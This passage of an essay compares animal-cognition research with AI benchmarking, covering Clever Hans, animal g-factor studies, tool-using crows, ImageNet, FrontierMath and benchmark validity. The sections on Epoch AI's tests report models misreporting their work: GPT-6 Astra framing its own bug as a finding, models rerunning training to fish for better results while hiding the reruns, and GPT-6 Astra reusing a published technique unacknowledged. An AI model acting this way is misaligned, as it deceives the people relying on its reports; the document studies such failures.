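The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied what the questioner knew. When questioners had seen the number on a card, the horse Hans tapped it correctly 98 percent of the time. When they held up a card without looking at it, he was right 8 percent of the time. He also did badly when blinkers kept him from seeing the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans was starting and stopping in response to these movements, which the questioners didn't know they were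 making. Pfungst then took the horse's role, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of numbers, and could usually stop at the right one by watching them.

Pfungst didn't have to define intelligence to test whether the horse Hans could read and count. He only had to assume that a horse with those abilities doesn't need a questioner who knows the answer. He also discovered Hans's actual skill, which was reading human movements that most spectators had missed.

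In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published a rule, known as Morgan's Canon, that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain what it did. Morgan had watched his dog Tony learn to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony liked to push his head through the railings to look at the road, and one day he lifted the latch by accident. He then took weeks to start going straight to the right place. A visitor who saw only the result might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

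Psychologists don't always agree on which mental processes are lower. A researcher can also explain a clever animal's behaviour by proposing a separate simple habit for each experiment, but as the list grows, it eventually becomes more plausible that the animal understood something. Morgan allowed explanations based on higher processes if there was independent evidence that the animal was capable of them.

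The canon helps researchers avoid crediting animals with too much, but they can also credit them with too little. In the 1990s, Daniel Povinelli tested whether chimpanzees could use a stick to push food out of a clear tube with a trap in the middle. One chimpanzee that had learned to avoid the trap kept avoiding it after he turned the tube over, although the trap was now on top and could not catch anything. This suggested that she was following a rule about where to put the stick and did not understand why food falls. But when Francisco Silva and colleagues gave adult humans a similar problem in 2005, many of them also avoided the harmless trap. People understand that food doesn't fall upward, so the same mistake in a chimpanzee is only weak evidence that she doesn't understand it.

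*The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) lists other reasons why an animal might fail a test. The mirror test suits only species with reasonable eyesight. A primate can pick up a tool with its hands, but a dolphin or a bird has to use its mouth. Animals also differ in self-control, so one that bumps into a transparent barrier in front of food may know the way round but be unable to resist the direct route.

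Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks the same question about machines, whose strange mistakes may come from a real lack of ability or from something superficial. Most of GPT-6 Astra's failures on ARC-AGI-3 had a superficial cause, since they disappeared when the model could keep its reasoning between moves.

### The search for a general factor in animals

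Researchers have also looked for a g factor in animals by giving the same individuals several tests. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviewed this work and found the strongest evidence in mice. A single factor usually accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in mice's scores, and mice that scored high on this factor also did better on tests of attention and reasoning.

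To check whether some mice do well on everything because they aren't afraid of the equipment, one research group measured 43 mice in 21 other ways, including running speed, balance and reactions to stress. General activity, physical ability and direct measures of fear did not explain the factor. Mice that scored high on it did explore more, but when researchers gave mice anti-anxiety drugs that made them explore more, their test scores did not improve.

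The evidence from great apes is mixed. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees, but they found none in 105 two-year-old children either, so their tests may have been bad at detecting one. William Hopkins and colleagues gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tests from almost the same set and did find a general factor. The results were much the same two years later, when they retested 86 of the animals. But Burkart and colleagues point out that the factor seemed to be missing when the researchers used rotation, an optional step in the analysis that makes separate factors easier to see.

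In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) averaged 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities instead of using factor analysis. The average was 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that correlation, an animal's score on one test accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in scores on another. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

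A factor that accounts for 35 percent of the variation sounds much more impressive than a correlation of 0.185, but the same animals could produce both figures. If n tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the largest factor accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With five tests and a correlation of 0.185, the largest factor's share of the variance is (1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5, or about 35 percent. With no correlation, it would still be 20 percent, because some factor has to be the largest. Small samples raise the share further, since a few animals will do well or badly on several tests by luck. The table shows some of the results that Burkart and colleagues collected. The last column is an estimate of what the same analysis would typically find in random numbers.

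| Animals | Number tested | Tests | Largest factor | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% | about 25% |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% | about 30% |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% | about 35% |
| Bowerbirds | 11 | 6 | 44% | about 40% |

The figures are well above chance for mice and macaques but not for the two bird species. Researchers would therefore need other evidence of a general factor in the birds, such as scores that rise together on every test more consistently than expected by chance.

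Later studies have not settled whether animals have a general factor of intelligence, or g. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 pigeons and found something like g only when they left out the reaction-time task. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* reports that wild magpies' performance on spatial memory, associative learning and counting tasks shared a factor, but that learning a location by watching another bird was not part of it. Dolan (2024), in *Canine intelligence*, reports a Hungarian study that found a general factor in dogs, and *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* makes a tentative case for one in bees. Aellen and colleagues (2021) reported a negative result in *No Evidence for General Intelligence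 in a Fish*.

Even a strong general factor could have a simple explanation. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of wild birds, points out that such a factor could appear because several tests depend on one mechanism, such as associative learning. If every test rewards a bird with food for learning which colour or place to choose, birds that learn such associations quickly will do well on all of them. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and does not justify conclusions about how animals' minds work or evolved. Huber (2017), in *Where is the evidence for general intelligence in nonhuman animals?*, thinks that rigorous tests suited to each species do not yet support the claim that nonhuman animals have general intelligence.

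Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina, who also replied to Burkart and colleagues, found that the review used several definitions of general intelligence, including flexible behaviour, learning, reasoning and having beliefs. These don't always occur together. In experiments with grackles and New Caledonian crows, for example, behavioural flexibility was independent of innovativeness and problem-solving speed. Buskell and Halina argue that each kind of general intelligence would probably need its own evolutionary explanation, so researchers can't explain how general intelligence evolved until they decide which kind they mean.

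Researchers interested in AGI also want to know how general a particular animal or machine is, but g only describes differences within a group. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* proposes a separate measure, under which a system is general if it has a strong bias towards solving easy problems. Suppose two animals each solve five of ten tasks. One solves the five easiest, whatever they are about. The other solves five tasks about finding hidden food, including the hardest of the ten, but fails easy tasks of other kinds. The first animal is more general by this measure. Researchers still have to choose the tasks and decide how hard each one is, so the measure has some of the same problems as Legg and Hutter's weights.

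### Inherited programs and new tools

According to *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, animals only run programs that evolution produced. Some animals come close to this description. Burkart and colleagues write that a digger wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to start the whole sequence again. Dornhaus describes desert bees that feed from a single species of cactus and inherit the ability to recognise and handle its flowers. Bumblebees, by contrast, may need quite a while to learn what a flower is, but they can also learn to get food from tunnels and mazes that scientists build.

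A critical rationalist would say that the bumblebee's genes contain the learning program and that experience only tunes it. Experiments can show how far a problem can differ from anything the bee's ancestors faced before the bee fails to solve it, though they can't show whether "tuning" is the right word.

Deutsch's main source on apes is Richard Byrne, who studied how mountain gorillas in Rwanda eat nettles. The plants sting, so a gorilla strips the leaves off the stem, twists off the leaf stalks, and folds the leaves into a bundle with the worst stings inside. Byrne found that gorillas used different grips but combined the main steps in the same way. Even gorillas with hands maimed by snares kept to the usual sequence. He concluded that young gorillas learn the sequence by watching. In his account, which he calls behaviour parsing, they notice which actions always occur and in what order,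 and can do so without knowing what any of the actions are for.

Byrne's account explains how an ape could learn a complicated skill without understanding it, but leaves open whether apes ever understand what they are doing. Fieldwork alone also can't reveal how much of the skill gorillas inherit. When Claudio Tennie and colleagues gave nettles to captive apes in 2008, the gorillas folded the leaves much as wild gorillas do, although they had not grown up among nettle-eating wild gorillas. Tennie's group thought much of the technique might be inherited. Byrne and colleagues replied in 2011 that different groups of gorillas organised the steps differently, as they would if gorillas learned from those around them.

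A more direct test of Deutsch's claim comes from Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, who in 2005 showed young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box with a stick. Some of the steps were useless, such as poking the stick into a hole at the top. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied these steps along with the rest. When it was clear, so that they could see the stick hitting a barrier, they mostly skipped the useless steps. Three- and four-year-old children copied everything with both boxes.

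If chimpanzees could only copy actions without any idea of their purpose, making the box transparent should not have changed what they did. A simpler explanation than full understanding is that they ignore actions that don't touch anything near the food, but even that requires them to take account of what an action does. The result also makes copying a poor sign of low intelligence, because the children copied more than the chimpanzees did.

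Learning also affects what an ape notices. Burkart and colleagues cite research finding that chimpanzees from communities that use sticks as tools readily see a new stick as a possible tool, while chimpanzees from communities without stick tools don't. The difference appears even when the two groups can't be told apart genetically, so it can't come from an inherited program alone.

The best-known case of an animal inventing a tool is Betty, a New Caledonian crow in Oxford. In 2002 she bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube, and she did it again in most later trials. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that New Caledonian crows caught in the wild also bend their tools when they make them from plant stems, so Betty may have been applying an ordinary habit of her species to wire rather than showing insight into an unfamiliar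 material.

Rooks are harder to explain this way, because people have not seen them use tools in the wild. In 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery gave the same problem to captive rooks that had already used ready-made wooden hooks, and the rooks also bent wire into hooks. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues put food out of reach behind a narrow opening and gave eight New Caledonian crows pieces that were too short to reach it. Some pieces were hollow and others fitted inside them. Without training or a demonstration, four of the crows joined two pieces into a tool long enough to reach the food. One of them later made tools from three and four pieces.

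New Caledonian crows can't have evolved a program for joining plastic tubes, but they probably did evolve a strong urge to pick up thin objects and push them into holes. A crow that keeps doing this may join two pieces by accident and then notice that the result is useful. The experiment shows that the birds can find and use a new solution, but not whether they pictured the longer tool before making it.

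Orangutans have solved a problem that looks even less like anything in their natural lives. In a study reported in 2007, Natacha Mendes and colleagues put a peanut beyond a finger's reach in a tall, narrow tube with a little water at the bottom. In the first trial, all five orangutans fetched water from a drinker and spat it into the tube until the peanut floated up. They were much faster in later trials. Control conditions made it unlikely that they were just spitting at the tube or spitting out of frustration.

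Pothos and Widdows conclude that animals are capable of technology and innovation, but seem to innovate only through gradual trial and error, without the sudden realisations behind some human inventions. The orangutans may have had such a realisation, though several minutes of trying things can look like insight to someone who sees only the successful attempt. Pothos and Widdows also find no evidence that animals do science, which involves testing ideas to find general principles. They agree with Deutsch on this, and nothing in these experiments contradicts them.

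The evidence therefore counts against the claim that animals only carry out inherited behaviours, but it is compatible with Deutsch's view that they can't create explanations. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that animals create no knowledge at all. Critical rationalists define knowledge as information that solves a problem, and a crow that has learned to join two tubes has such information, which its genes did not contain.

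### Animal tests for machines

Matthew Crosby and his colleagues turned such experiments into a contest for AI systems in 2019. In the Animal-AI Olympics, a program controlled a simple creature in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, boxes and balls that stood for food. The tests included finding food behind barriers, remembering where a ball had rolled out of sight, and pushing an object to make a path. *The limits of machine intelligence*, which Crosby wrote with Shevlin and two others, explains that the programs could practise in a general "playground" but had no experience with the tests, as in many animal studies.

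The competition had 300 tests in ten categories, and the best entry passed fewer than half of them. The entrants did much better on tests where they could go straight to visible food than on tests where they had to keep track of things they could not see.

Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of the tests to 52 children aged 6 to 10 and compared their results with those of 30 AI systems, including the two best from the competition. The systems were about as good as the children at basic navigation. They were much worse at taking detours, working out where food must be by ruling out other places, and remembering hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools. An overall score would have shown that the children were ahead, but the separate results also showed which abilities the systems lacked. The comparison wasn't quite fair as a measure of learning, because the children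 had years of experience with real objects.

In 2024 Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues had general-purpose language models control the creature through written commands, using images of the arena. The models completed some of the tests without special training for the task. The researchers could compare them directly with the children and the 2019 entrants, and the children still did better than the models. The models were of GPT-4o's generation, so the result is little evidence of how the systems of late 2026 would do, such as GPT-6 Astra, which can work out unfamiliar games.

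Drawing on animal research, Shevlin and colleagues suggest that "intelligence" may not name one neatly defined capacity. Many animals can learn to associate one thing with another, fewer can learn by watching their own kind, and fewer still seem able to reason about causes. Shevlin and colleagues propose giving each animal or machine an intelligence profile, listing what kinds of learning it can do, how well it transfers what it has learned, and how long it remembers it.

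An animal's cognitive abilities can be very uneven. Dornhaus gives the example of the reed warbler, which can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own even when they differ only subtly. But if the egg hatches, the warbler feeds the cuckoo chick, which looks nothing like its own young. This is probably because warblers catch most of the eggs, so evolution put little pressure on them to recognise the chicks. Dornhaus notes more generally that one cognitive ability is a poor guide to whether a species has others. The odd failures of language models are therefore less peculiar to machines than they may seem, although training produces them in a different way than evolution does.

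Researchers can use a profile to say that a new system remembers better than the last one but plans no better, without deciding whether it is more intelligent. They don't need a total like the one Hendrycks and colleagues calculate.

### The house cat

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who has long disputed that language models will lead to human-level AI, said in 2026 that no robot is as smart as a house cat. Shevlin and colleagues had similarly written in 2019 that even the most ingenious artificial systems fell "dramatically short" of the general intelligence of many animals.

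Robots have improved much since then. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis reported results for general-purpose language models controlling a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

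Robots can pack car parts and no cat could, so cats aren't better than robots at everything. But LeCun has usually made a narrower claim, that cats understand the physical world well enough to plan their movements in it. A cat in a strange house soon learns which shelves will hold it, where the food is and how to avoid the dog. On a production line, by contrast, the parts and the task are known in advance. A 61 percent success rate in a simulation also suggests that controlling a body is still difficult for models that can prove famous theorems. These results neither refute LeCun's claim nor test it.

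Researchers could compare robots with cats the way comparative psychologists compare species. They could put both in unfamiliar rooms, hide something for each to find, and vary the barriers, floors and hiding places. They would have to allow for the cat's better balance and the robot's lack of hunger, and check that the robot had not learned the rooms during training. They could then identify which of these tasks cats still do better, without deciding whether a cat has general intelligence.

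Most AI research has needed only these methods from the study of animals. The designers of Animal-AI had to know what a detour test measures and how an animal might pass it by a trick, and any engineer can learn from Pfungst's example alone to hide the answers from both the system and the people testing it. Neither requires deciding whether crows are intelligent.

People who treat the cat as a milestone on the way to AGI assume that cats have some of the general intelligence that people have, so a robot with a cat's abilities would be part of the way there. On Deutsch's view, a robot could match a cat in every respect and still not be a step toward AGI.

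## What benchmarks achieved without a definition, and what they missed

For about forty years, machine-learning researchers have chosen tasks with known answers, competed for the best score, and kept the methods that won. They have mostly avoided milestones that are hard to judge, such as matching a house cat's intelligence. Their approach, called the common task framework or common-task method, is the longest-running example of AI research without a definition of intelligence.

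### The common-task method

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that an engineer named Pierce had earlier accused researchers of being taken in by the glamour of a would-be theory when they should have looked at performance. Frederick Jelinek of IBM answered this criticism in the mid-1980s by promoting a method that put performance first. With data from IBM and money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, the method soon spread through speech recognition and machine translation.

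*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) lists the standard ingredients, which fit together like this:

1. The organisers state a task and decide what counts as a correct answer. For example, a program must name the main object in a photograph.
2. They publish a large set of examples with the correct answers, and every team trains its program on them.
3. They keep the answers to a second set of examples secret.
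4. They score every team's answers on this hidden set by the same fixed rule, usually automatically.
5. They post the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams study what the leaders did, change it and try again.

Nobody involved in a benchmark needs a theory of the ability it tests. The organisers need only enough correct answers, which ordinary people can often supply, and a team can win with a method whose success it can't explain. Other teams will copy the method anyway, because they can run it and see the score. Over many years this works a little like natural selection, which produced eyes without a theory of optics. The hidden test set matters most. A program that has only memorised the published examples will fail on the new ones in the hidden set, so a high score there is evidence that the program has learned patterns that hold more widely.

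*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) contrasts benchmark-driven research with the early days of AI, when researchers made grand claims about solving general intelligence. The common-task method turned later researchers toward concrete problems. They now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best published score.

The hidden set becomes less reliable with repeated use, however, because each reported score reveals something about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions. A team could answer yes to all of them, then change one answer at a time, keeping each change that raised the score. After 101 submissions, the team would know every answer without having improved its program.

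Competitors can do a milder version of this without meaning to. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that teams use leaderboard feedback to adjust their designs, which then fit that particular test too closely. The competition website Kaggle therefore uses one part of the hidden set for live scores and another for the final ranking. ARC Prize faced the same risk with ARC-AGI. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret puzzles by 2024.

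### ImageNet in 2012

The method's most famous success came in computer vision. Teams in the ImageNet challenge received about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, from breeds of dog to kitchen appliances. A program could offer five labels for each test photograph, and it made an error if none was correct. The winners' error rates were 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large neural network. Its error rate was about 15 percent, and the next best team's was 26 percent.

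Neural networks were decades old by then, but most vision researchers preferred to work out by hand which image features a program should look for. The score changed their minds after years of argument had failed to. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) notes that people often date the deep learning revolution to this result. Within about two years nearly all the leading teams used neural networks, and by 2017 the best error rate was below 3 percent.

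The organisers had to define their task, but they did so without defining seeing. They took categories from an existing database of English words and paid people online to check the labels.

By the end of the decade, so many teams had tuned their programs on ImageNet that the scores might have become meaningless. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested this by collecting new photographs with the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the original scores had overstated how well the programs would do on other photographs. But the programs stayed in almost the same order, and those that had gained most on the old photographs also gained most on the new ones, so the scores were still a good guide to which programs were better. Recht's group concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that years of competition on one test had done little damage.

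### Two research communities

While the ImageNet teams were competing, a much smaller community was explicitly working on AGI, usually starting from a definition or a theory of the mind. Wang built a reasoning system around adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Goertzel designed a system with many interacting parts. Hutter, Joel Veness and others scaled AIXI down to a program that a computer could run, and around 2010 it learned noughts and crosses, a very simple kind of poker and a small version of Pac-Man. This showed that a mathematical theory of intelligence could guide the design of a working program. But none of these designs grew into a system that could hold a conversation or write software.

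Today's general systems came mostly out of work on narrow benchmarks. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly every current language model. They made their case for it by raising the best score on a standard English-to-German translation test by more than two points. Language models first train on predicting the next word, a task that Jelinek's group at IBM used in the 1970s to help speech recognisers choose between phrases that sound alike. Neither group needed a view about what general intelligence is.

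However, nobody had set up a competition for a machine that could do everything. A field that cared only about leaderboards might have gone on building separate programs for translation, speech and photographs. The push to combine them came largely from people who took AGI seriously. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with AGI as its goal. In 2015 its researchers reported that a single learning program, with the same settings for every game, had learned to play 49 Atari games and reached at least 75 percent of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. The program used the kind of neural network that had won ImageNet, but the researchers judged it across many environments, as Legg and Hutter's definition requires. OpenAI also began with AGI as its goal, and its founders included Sutskever, from the winning ImageNet team.

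In 2006 Hutter offered a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, reasoning that a program can compress text well only if it can predict it, and that predicting it takes knowledge. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the file as a benchmark, and OpenAI reported GPT-2's score on it in 2019.

The machine-learning community therefore supplied nearly all the methods, though much of the ambition came from AGI researchers. The machine-learning community also had far more people, money and computing power, so this was not a fair comparison of benchmarks with theories. Nobody knows what Wang or Goertzel could have built with the same resources. But the expectation that work on narrow tasks would yield only narrow programs was wrong.

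### FrontierMath

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath shows how fast scores can now rise. Mathematicians write original problems for it, and a model earns a point only if its final answer is correct. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. When Epoch AI announced the set in July 2025, the best score was 6.25 percent, or 3 of 48 problems, according to the Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent. In September 2026 the newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI now keeps private.

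The last of these scores comes from a corrected test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the old version had wrong answers for all 19, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 62 percent on it, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent would mean it solved about 60 percent of the problems with correct answers. The final jump was still large, but it may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

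OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of its problems, which might have given its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports evidence against this. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see. The difference is not statistically significant, but if OpenAI had trained the model on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on them.

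A correct answer also doesn't show how a model reached it. Jay Pantone, who works on methods of counting, wrote two problems that several OpenAI models solved. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that he found the solutions valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. The solutions are evidence that models can get answers, but weaker evidence that models have mastered Pantone's field.

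The set is saturated, with a top score of 97.6 percent, and can't separate the best models. At METR, the nonprofit where David Rein works, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities they study are also getting harder to measure.

### The proofs of 2026

Solving an open problem is better evidence than any of these scores, because no answer key can leak. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The solution proves that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

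On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, which needs no outside force. The same day Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it and confirmed it the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

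Within mathematics, gains on benchmarks carried over to work outside them. The proofs make it implausible that high scores on FrontierMath came from a particular skill at problems with short answers that somebody already knew.

The proofs also show that AI can do far more than people can explain. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't yet say why. Similarly, AI researchers know that the models can do such mathematics, but not how.

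### Tests on real work

The same generation of models does much worse at ordinary office work, at least by Epoch AI's standards. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and running a pilot experiment. They graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

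Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In the pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a tight output limit on the models it was studying that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employee would have to notice the mistake, redo the runs and rewrite the conclusion, which might take longer than doing the experiment from scratch.

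In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the staff standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index must miss something that matters for this work.

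The finding that no model passed any task is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and that job is now partly automated. If the testers drop every task that a model passes, they will always find that no model passes. The tasks also all come from a single employer.

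### A test of AI research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that is closer to invention. It is based on a recent paper by human researchers on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye told two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye then compared each model's improvement with the one in the paper.

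Sol achieved 35 percent of the human researchers' gain when judged generously. But its technique made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating runs until one did well. With equal training time and no repeated runs, it achieved 15 percent, mostly by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not help.

Both models had inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical training and reporting the best outcome. Suppose a useless technique leaves the trained model's true score at 60, and chance varies each run's score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will then average about 63. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. Sol's final report omitted its own reruns.

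Newer models did better, but the paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published technique without saying so, and Owen and Bye attribute most of that score to memory. They tested only one invention, so the models might do better or worse on others. Owen and Bye also stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

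The proofs differ from the failed inventions in that a proof checker can verify a model's argument at every stage, while no program can determine whether a research idea is worth pursuing or a finding is just a flaw in the experiment. Hong and colleagues found the same division in office work, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that involve judgment. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* criticizes the usual tests of AI research for covering only narrow tasks with easily verifiable results. Benchmark designers prefer tasks they can mark automatically, and companies train models on the same kinds of task, so the scores are likely to be highest where progress has been fastest.

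### What the name of a benchmark promises

Designers usually name a benchmark after an ability, such as reasoning or understanding language. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after, and Raji and colleagues think that no benchmark of general ability can have it. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street puppet, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The rooms hold rather arbitrary collections, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. A dataset that is supposed to represent vision or language in general has the same defect, since any finite set of examples reflects what somebody happened to collect. Raji and colleagues want researchers to use benchmarks for specific tasks and to stop treating them as measures of general progress.

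Neural networks trained on ImageNet became better at labelling photographs, but it was wrong to describe this as learning to recognise objects the way people do. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually answered "cat", but networks trained on ImageNet usually answered "elephant". Their ImageNet scores had come largely from recognising textures, which works well on ordinary photographs.

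Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how carefully designers support the names they choose. They began with 46,114 conference papers from 2018 to 2024, kept the 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and had 29 experts review them. Some of the main results are:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Used a contested definition, among those that gave one | 47.8% |
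| Gave evidence that the test measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Chose questions at least partly because they were easy to get | 27.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but the figures for statistics and real-world tasks are so low that an error of a few points wouldn't matter.

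Questions chosen for convenience can mislead in ways that are easy to overlook. Bean and colleagues give the example of a school mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. Epoch AI has begun to review benchmarks. In October 2026 it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and it lacked the information to judge four others.

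A benchmark's name can also be misleading when the test measures something broader. If a benchmark measures mathematical reasoning in particular, its scores should agree with other mathematics tests much more than with tests of other skills. Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same skill convergent validity, and the lack of agreement between tests of different skills discriminant validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies these ideas to 56 benchmarks. In Epoch AI's comparison, benchmarks of different kinds agreed almost as closely as benchmarks of the same kind, so much of a model's score on a mathematics test could reflect how well it does on tests in general.

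### A score that rises while reasoning does not

Strict marking is a common reason that a benchmark score fails to reflect the ability it is named for. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of benchmarks rely at least partly on exact matching, which counts a response as correct only if it matches the stored answer, and that 21.1 percent require a special format.

Suppose a company tests a model on 200 word problems and calls the result a measure of mathematical reasoning. The model solves 120 of them, but for 40 of those it gives an answer such as "42 apples" when the marking program accepts only "42". The program marks those 40 wrong, so the model scores 40 percent. The company then trains it only to give bare numbers. The model still solves 120 problems, but its score rises to 60 percent.

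An announcement that the model's mathematical reasoning had improved by 20 points would be false. The model did get better at following instructions about format, which is useful. The company could discover this without a theory of reasoning, either by having people mark both sets of answers or by testing whether the old model could follow the format on questions that need no mathematics.

Leaked questions can have the same effect. GSM8K is a popular set of school word problems that probably appeared in the training data of many models. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly memorised the old ones. The scores of the leading models at the time hardly dropped, so most of their gains were real.

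Bean and colleagues recommend that designers start by defining precisely what they want to measure. This requires much less than the understanding-first view, though the two sound similar. Researchers who can't agree on a definition can still say what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. The Scale AI researchers needed little more than that to design their test.

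### Predicting results from the demands of a task

Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to fix benchmarks by first measuring what each question demands. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand. These include logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, knowledge of natural science, keeping track of what other people think, and knowing what one doesn't know. Two others cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o, a language model, rates each question using the rubrics. *Scales++* (2025), a later paper that uses this approach, gives the range of ratings as 0 to 5. A question about the boiling point of a rare metal might get 4 for natural science and 0 for logical reasoning, and a seating puzzle might get the reverse.

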